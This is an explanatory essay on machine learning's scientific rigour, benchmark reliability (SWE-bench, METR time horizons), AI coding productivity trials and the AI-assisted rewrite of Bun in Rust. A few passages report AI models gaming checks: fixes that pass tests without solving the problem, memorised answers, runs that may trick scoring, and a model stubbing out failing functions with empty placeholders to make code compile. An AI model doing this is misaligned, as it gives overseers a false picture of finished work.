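Weather forecasts can be tested blind because nobody knows tomorrow's weather. The standard physical approach solves equations for the atmosphere on a supercomputer many times, from slightly different starting points. GenCast, another Google DeepMind program, instead learned from four decades of weather data. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues tested it on 2019, a year left out of its training. GenCast beat the leading physical system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast lead time. That figure doesn't measure how much better its forecasts were.

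A test on a past year is not fully blind, but in February 2025 the European centre began running its own machine-learning model daily alongside its physical one. The physical model is still needed to estimate the current state of the atmosphere and to forecast some rare events. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that the physical model still did better on record heat, cold and wind, which by definition fall outside the range of the training data for that place.

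These programs have many methods in common, so a researcher who learns them can move from protein structure to weather forecasting. AlphaFold 2 uses attention, a technique from language processing that lets a network learn which parts of its input to weight most heavily. AlphaFold 3 and GenCast both use diffusion, a technique also used in image generators, in which a network turns random noise into a plausible answer step by step.

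AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures and GenCast predicts weather, but neither can do the other's task. The general-purpose models behind chatbots, by contrast, accept almost any question in words. Successes across the sciences are therefore evidence that a method is broad, but little evidence that any one system is. The method's breadth also depends on the available data. Researchers could train models on decades of publicly funded protein structures and decades of global atmospheric records. They have much less data for RNA, with only 116 new RNA-only structures added to the main public archive in 2024, and the techniques that worked well on proteins have so far done little for RNA.

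## Has the research itself become more rigorous?

Researchers designed AlphaFold 2 and GenCast largely by trial and error, with no theory to predict how well either program would perform. Since 2017, people in the field have argued publicly about whether machine learning has matured as a science or is a craft that happens to work.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, for a paper he had published with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In a speech the two had written together, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to *Google AI Expert*, a later news report, he pointed out that alchemists made real discoveries but also believed in curing diseases with leeches. He complained that researchers often didn't know why their methods worked. That might be acceptable for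 a photo-sharing service, but he thought society now relied on machine learning for more important things. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* makes the related point that the technology found most of its early uses in advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes did little harm.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, wrote the best-known reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineering usually comes before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. He also thought insisting on theory had done harm. By his account, researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years because there was no mathematical guarantee that training would succeed, and they favoured methods they could prove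 things about.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants theory to come first, but a weaker one to anyone who wants better experiments. In 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues proposed that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its results. James Watt could have run similar tests on a steam engine without waiting for thermodynamics.

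### Four bad habits

In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt made a more detailed complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, using some of their own papers as examples. They describe four habits, including presenting speculation as explanation. For example, in 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. They attributed its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly a drift in the inputs each layer receives, but never specified how to measure the drift. Another paper that year already called the explanation well known. Later work suggests the explanation may be wrong, although the technique is useful either way.

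Researchers also fail to identify which change produced an improvement. Every method has hyperparameters, settings that people choose before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. In 2018 Gábor Melis and colleagues re-examined several advances in language modelling that researchers had credited to new network designs, and found that the gains came from better settings. When all the designs were tuned with equal care, one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

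The third habit is "mathiness", or mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training algorithm, included a theorem about simpler problems than those neural networks pose, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him that a paper needed more equations because reviewers like them.

The last habit is loose language. A 2017 paper claimed "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer, but its program had low error only on pictures like those it was trained on, whereas dermatologists have to deal with whatever their patients have. Similarly, researchers who examined a "reading comprehension" test found that 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence of the passage, and only 2% required several sentences.

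Lipton and Steinhardt picked these examples by hand, mostly from researchers they admire, so the examples don't show how common the habits are. They also say that reproducibility standards had risen far above those of a decade earlier. Bean and colleagues provide better evidence of frequency, since they reviewed benchmark articles and found that few used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

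### Leakage in other sciences

Scientists who use machine learning as a tool can make another mistake, called leakage, in which a model gets information during development that it should not have. As of May 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had listed 41 papers reporting such errors in 30 fields, affecting 648 studies, in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 studies had problems.

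Some of the studies had no separate test set. In others, the same case appeared in both the training and the test data, or the model was given a stand-in for the answer, as it would be if it diagnosed high blood pressure from a list of the patient's drugs.

Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran four studies of civil war from leading political-science journals. Each had reported that complex models predicted wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One team had filled gaps in the historical records using the training and test data together, so the training data contained estimates based partly on the test cases. Two other teams misused a dataset whose gaps had already been filled, and the fourth gave its model proxies for the outcome. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. After correction, the complex models were not substantively better than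 logistic regression in any of the four studies.

The total of 648 is hard to interpret because it comes from reviews meant to find errors, and nobody has counted all the studies that might have had them. It also covers work by people who use machine learning rather than people who develop its methods.

### Advances over a badly tuned rival

Researchers can make a new method look better than it is by tuning it more carefully than the method they compare it with. Suppose an old method scores 70% with its default settings and 76% with the best ones. A researcher tries 50 combinations of settings for her new method and reaches 75%. If she runs the old method only once, with its defaults, she can truthfully report a gain of 5 points, even though the old method would beat hers by a point with its best settings. This can happen without any dishonesty, because she has much more reason to improve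 her own method than the old one.

Several groups have checked for this by re-running published methods under the same conditions. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* describes a test by Kevin Musgrave of Cornell University, who worked on image retrieval. In this field, a network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same thing, such as one species of bird, get similar lists. Researchers had published many supposedly better loss functions, which define what counts as an error during training.

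Musgrave and his colleagues compared a dozen loss functions. They used the same network and the same kind of search for good settings for each one, and chose the settings without looking at the test pictures. Earlier papers had often compared a new loss function on a newer network with an old one on an older network, or stopped training when the test score was highest. Under equal conditions, accuracy had not improved since 2006.

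In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural methods for recommending things like films or products, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Six of the seven often lost to much simpler techniques, such as finding people with similar histories and recommending what they liked. The seventh beat the simple techniques but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. The other 11 may have worked as advertised, but a method that outsiders can't run is of little use as evidence.

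A third group, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared 81 algorithms for pruning, which removes connections from a network so that it needs less computation to run. The group found no clear evidence that pruning had improved over ten years, partly because the original papers had rarely made proper comparisons.

These results seem to conflict with the ImageNet studies, in which the ranking of network designs held up on a rebuilt test. The difference is probably due to who ran the baseline. Each team in the ImageNet contest tuned its own entry as hard as it could, whereas in an ordinary paper the same person runs both the new method and the old one.

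### Hardt's account of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, one of the two researchers behind *ImageNot*, has written a book about why such contests work. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase repeated in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). According to statistical theory, researchers should lock a test set away, because if they keep adjusting their models to it, the models will eventually fit its quirks. Instead, researchers put their test sets online, where popular ones are downloaded millions of times.

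In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that benchmarks survived this treatment because they were useful for their rankings rather than their scores. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in only ten categories, appears in more than 15,000 papers and still ranks popular models in much the same order as ImageNet does. Focusing on rankings also changes how to build a test. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends collecting only one label per picture when annotators are unreliable, so that the effort saved can go into labelling more pictures.

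Hardt thinks language models have broken this arrangement, because some were trained on more material resembling the test than others were. His group's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material for a benchmark before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) describes the method, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) report results for 61 models on 24 benchmarks. After this training, rankings that had often contradicted each other largely agreed. The score after this training measures a model's potential, which matters to researchers, but customers who use the model as sold may care more about the original score.

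When many benchmarks are combined into one ranking, adding weaker models can also change the order of the stronger ones. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests out of three. A leads with an average position of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weaker models that lose to both on those two tests but come between B and A on the third. A's average position falls to 2, B's stays at 1.67, and B takes the lead, although neither model's scores have changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular collections of tests can reorder the top models in the same way.

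A ranking can only show which model is better. Engineers in a mature field should also be able to predict how well something will work before they build it.

### Predicting a model before training it

Scaling laws are the clearest example of such a prediction. As researchers train larger language models on more text, the loss falls along a smooth curve. The loss measures error and is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. Researchers can fit the curve to small models and use it to estimate the loss of a large one.

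In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that remains at any scale, because text is never fully predictable. DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Roughly the same computing power could train a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. That would cut the data term from 0.251 to 0.163 and raise the size term only from 0.052 to 0.083, lowering the predicted loss to 1.94. The typical probability given to the right token should then rise from 13.6% to 14.4%.

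Two other analyses of the same experiments also favoured smaller models and more text. DeepMind built the smaller model, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher by more than 7 points on MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. None of the models used to derive the formula had much more than 16 billion weights, so DeepMind was predicting how a model larger than any of them would perform.

But the formula was faulty. Researchers at Epoch AI tried to reproduce it in 2024 and had to read the data points off a published graph. They found that DeepMind's formula fitted the points badly and had implausibly small margins of error. Their corrected version gives 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, which keeps the two models in the same order but roughly halves the gap between them.

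### Copying settings from small models

Companies can't afford to try dozens of hyperparameter combinations on their largest models, and settings that suit a small network usually don't suit a big one. Theory has helped with this. For example, the last layer of a network adds up the signals of n neurons. If the weights are random, the sum grows in proportion to √n, so the traditional recipe divides it by √n. But training changes the signals in a common direction, so the sum of those changes grows in proportion to n. With 10,000 neurons, the recipe divides by 100, and each signal has to change by only 0.01 to move the output by 1 (10,000 × 0.01 / 100).

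Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that very wide networks of this kind, which theorists call lazy, barely alter their internal signals during training. Dividing by n instead means that each signal must change by 1, which forces the network to learn new features. The same contrast appeared in an experiment where a small network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons grew and lined up with the other network's three. When they multiplied it by 30, the neurons hardly moved, although the error still fell.

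Applying this reasoning to every layer produces a recipe in which the best settings stay nearly constant as the network gets wider. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for the same-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and the tuning took only 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

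### Whether a theory is coming

Simon and his 13 co-authors believe that results like these will grow into a theory they call learning mechanics. They point out that researchers can record every weight and signal in a network, so networks are hard to understand only because they are complex. Mathematicians can also solve some cases exactly. If you remove the nonlinear steps from a deep network, the equations show that it learns stronger patterns in its data before weaker ones. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones.

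The solvable cases leave out a lot, and no one has unified them. Some exclude feature learning, and so overestimate how much data a network needs. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws, which described the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them, and they list predicting scaling laws as an open problem. They also concede that theory plays little role in daily practice. Their title is a forecast by people who work on the theory. They also mention LeCun's comparison to the steam engine, which supports the forecast only to the extent that deep learning is similar.

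Recht, who helped write the alchemy speech, now describes the field differently. In argmin's *Benchmarking Culture* he writes that machine learning "has no foundation beyond evaluation", which he says is a description and not a criticism. Researchers show that a method predicts something and share the data and code, then others try to beat it. Kolter (2024) still offered a "lukewarm defense" of alchemy in *Is this really science?*, a keynote at a workshop on understanding neural networks.

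Other researchers take apart networks that have already learned something. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network adds numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. It turns each number into waves and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The researchers then tested this explanation. When they removed the few wave frequencies that the network seemed to use, its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others, it improved slightly. Rahimi had asked for this kind of experiment, but it explains only one sum in one tiny network. Anthropic's study of addition in Claude is a partial step towards doing the same for commercial models.

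### Reviewers and closed models

Conference reviewing does not guarantee quality. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 37%. So the committees did better than chance, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

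*Position* (2025) argues that conferences should publish refutations and critiques. They have no formal way to deal with flawed papers after publication, it argues, so disputes end up in places with no impartial judge. It can be hard even to say what a failed check means, because research on reproducibility covers several topics. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sort it into eight in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*

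Company secrecy is a bigger obstacle for the models that outsiders hear most about. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and computing power from its 2023 report on the model, which Recht calls a press release formatted like a paper. Outside researchers can query a closed model, but they can't retrain it with one part removed, check its training data for test questions or look at its weights. Simon and colleagues' point that researchers can measure everything in a network is right only when the researchers have full access to it.

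Outside checks can still work if someone independent controls the test. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, recalls that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet in 2015. Teams had to submit their answers to the organisers' server, so the organisers caught Baidu submitting far more often than the rules allowed. Thais also describes how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, working outside the companies, found racial and gender bias in commercial face-recognition systems, and the companies then made those systems safer. Tests like theirs can show that a system fails, but they seldom show why.

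### A predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Developers can now estimate a large language model's loss before training it, and use small trials to choose many of its settings. They are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and a single mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems, assuming its mistakes are independent. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. A steady improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden advance on the whole problem. To forecast that advance, a developer would need to know how many steps the problems take, how accurate the model will be at each step, and whether its mistakes are independent. A scaling law for loss doesn't provide any of this information.

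## Programming tests and the speed of working programmers

Programming is a convenient skill to test, because a computer can check whether code works. On SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, the top score rose from 2% in October 2023 to 81% in early 2026. Measurements of how much AI helps working programmers vary widely. In one trial, AI made programmers 19% slower, while at one company the number of code changes per developer doubled.

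### How a bug report becomes a test item

Many open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub, where anyone can read it and file an issue, which is a bug report or a feature request. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. The pull request often adds tests, short programs that check the new behaviour.

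In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this history into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each fix and dropped any item where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 items.

The model has no access to the tests. Its answer counts only if it passes all of them, including a median of 51 that check whether it has broken something else.

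The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items. But a simple search program chose which files the model saw, and about two-thirds of the time the program picked none of the files that needed changing. When given exactly the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Later models could search the code and run it themselves.

By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, but that was on SWE-bench Verified, the vetted set of 500 problems. The rise from 2% to 81% therefore reflects better models, better harnesses and a cleaner set of problems.

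### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

The top score on the Verified set had risen by only six points in the previous six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. The company took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems.

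The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the issue described. One pull request had fixed three bugs, and the model was told about only one of them but tested on all three.

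The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. It comes to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved every sound problem and failed those 82 would score 83.6%, so the test had very little left to measure once scores reached 80.9%.

Some models can pass an unfair test because the answer was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had such a parameter. An overly strict test therefore favours a model that has memorised the original fix over one that produces its own. If all 31 successes came from memorisation, they added 6 points to the model's score.

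OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks, but retracted the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that software flagged 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so the company estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

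Some of these faults make a task too easy. If the hidden tests check only part of the requested feature, an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers picked this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents picked it in 4.1%.

Models must be passing many of the broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 of the 731 tasks. If 200 are broken, it passed at least 56 of those, even if it also passed every sound task. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix. Because broken tasks can raise or lower a score, nobody can correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

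### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Maintainers look at more than test results when they decide whether to merge a change. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests as they normally would. METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before, and didn't tell them which changes were written by AI.

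The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much these decisions depend on the reviewer. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the automated ones, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

Sometimes the reviewers objected to style. In other cases the fix broke other code, or passed the tests without solving the reported problem. Anthropic's models did not improve steadily on these problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the review much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more fixes that passed the tests without solving the problem. The next model, Claude Opus 4, failed the tests less often, but reviewers rejected many of its additional passing fixes for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet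 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

METR does not conclude that the models cannot produce acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may do better. But a score of 60% does not mean that a model can fix 60% of bugs, because the score does not include a reviewer's judgment.

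### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

A test of the model alone can't show how much time it saves a person. In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 experienced developers working on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects were large and old, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code.

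The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. Random assignment prevented them from saving AI for the easy tasks. Because they defined the tasks beforehand, producing more code or splitting one job into several couldn't make AI seem more useful than it was.

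The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Machine learning experts who read a description of the study predicted a saving of 38%, and economists who read it predicted 39%.

The estimate is imprecise because there were so few developers. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown may have been tiny, but a saving of the size everyone expected is very unlikely. The developers were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, so their error was specific to the effect of AI.

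Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. They also slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, where they presumably needed the least help. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, and say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

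### Why the second trial is hard to read

METR (2026) started another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks now took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a slowdown of 9%, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

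Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 60% on the other two. The overall saving is 16%. If she keeps those two out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

There were other problems. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long any one task took.

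There was some selection in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. This may have made the slowdown look larger than it was, though METR found the problem much more widespread in the second trial.

METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favor a high estimate. The data don't include times for tasks that nobody submitted, and no reanalysis can recover them.

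### A company that doubled its pull requests

Companies keep a record of every change to their code, so researchers can study output without asking anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

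The monthly number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other changes at the company could have contributed to this, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only about 14% and 18%, and neither figure was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

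The gain doesn't seem to come mainly from staff finding ways to meet the company's target without doing more work. Developers could have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The records don't show whether the additional code was worth having.

Someone also has to check the code, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews with written comments fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, while automated AI reviews rose from 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but that measure misses problems that appear later, such as code that is hard to maintain. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found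 that AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of human review than code written by people.

### How the results can all be true

The results from METR's first trial and Hao He's company are more consistent than their headline figures suggest, because they involved different kinds of code. At the company, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could have been due to chance. METR's trial used only large projects, averaging about ten years old. The tools also improved between early 2025, when METR ran that trial, and April 2026.

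A developer can take longer on each task and still finish more tasks per month. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. If she runs three AI agents at once, each on a separate task, every task might take three hours, or 50% longer. She would still complete three tasks in three hours instead of six, which doubles her output.

Writing code is only part of producing software, so a team that writes more code doesn't finish proportionally more software. If a release takes 30 hours of coding and 70 hours of planning, reviewing and testing, and AI makes the coding three times as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to 80. The team can then release 25% more often. If the extra code also takes longer to review, the gain is smaller. A team can avoid that delay by reviewing less, as the company did, but it then accepts more risk.

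SWE-bench leaves out most of the work in those 70 hours. In its tasks, someone has already written down the problem, and nobody has to approve the fix or maintain it. A model can therefore score 80% and still save an experienced developer little time.

### What Bun's rewrite shows

Individual projects can look far more impressive than these averages. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and he was tired of crashes caused by memory mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used AI to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of those mistakes. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5, so he is writing about his employer's product.

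Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files. Then he ran up to 64 copies of it at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for mistakes in it. At first the copies interfered with one another's work. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, the model replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Each time he changed the instructions and continued.

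After 11 days, the new version passed Bun's tests on all six types of system it supports. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports a cost of roughly $165,000 at commercial prices. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June 2026. Willison (2026), an outside programmer, found a version of Bun newer than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim.

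A single success is enough to show that, by mid-2026, AI agents directed by an expert could produce more than a million lines of code that worked well enough to ship. SWE-bench could not have shown this, because its reference fixes average only 33 lines.

The project is much weaker evidence of how much faster AI makes programmers in general. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year, but no team tried, and METR's developers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points on work they had just finished. Sumner also says he would not have accepted a year without improvements for users. Without AI, he would have kept the Zig version and tightened its coding rules. AI therefore made a project worthwhile that nobody would otherwise have done, and comparing working times doesn't capture that benefit.

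It was also an unusually suitable job for AI. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had tests with about a million checks, written in a language that didn't need translating. Most programmers starting something new have neither a specification like this nor existing tests. One success also doesn't show how often such attempts fail, since people seldom write about the rewrites they abandon. To estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, researchers have to test it on many tasks and count the failures. Sumner also planned to tidy up the Rust code only after its official release, so we can't tell from his account how much work it will take to maintain.

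## The length of task a model can finish

METR, which ran the trials with developers, also measures the time horizons of AI models: the length of task a model can finish, counted as the time a skilled person would need for it. By this measure, the best models could finish four-minute tasks in March 2023 and tasks of about a working week in autumn 2026. The tasks they can finish are far shorter on real work at OpenAI and Google.

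### How METR measures it

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times they took when they succeeded, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

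METR then runs each model six times on every task. A program scores the results, and people review any run in which the model may have tricked the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Base-2 logarithms count doublings in task length, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls with each doubling. Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 0.58. The model has a 76% chance of finishing a 4-hour task, which is two doublings shorter than h, and a 36% chance of finishing a 32-hour task.

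The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 and rearranging gives:

log₂ h − log₂ t = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / β = 1.386 / 0.58 = 2.39

The 80% horizon is therefore 2.39 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 3.1 hours (16 hours divided by 5.2). At 99%, the curve gives only 4 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability. That is a good reason not to leave a model with a 16-hour horizon unsupervised on a 16-hour job. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because METR finds that the horizon at 80% success has grown at a very similar rate.

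A horizon measures how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can still succeed far more often on some tasks of that length than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From four minutes to a working week

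| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The first four figures are METR's, as listed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November it published an update with longer tasks. The figure for Astra comes from that update, as reported by the news site The Information and cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Because the tasks changed, the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

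The horizon's growth rate also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days with its original tasks and 89 days with a larger set. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 10 in a year and the second by 17. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November update, which again means tenfold growth in a year.

### How firm the figures are

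METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be a statistical artefact.

*How to game the METR plot* reports that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length, even though this was the middle of its range. A model that happened to do well on a few of them could have moved up the chart noticeably.

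The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about those times. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR hired unusually fast or slow people, every horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles old and new horizons alike.

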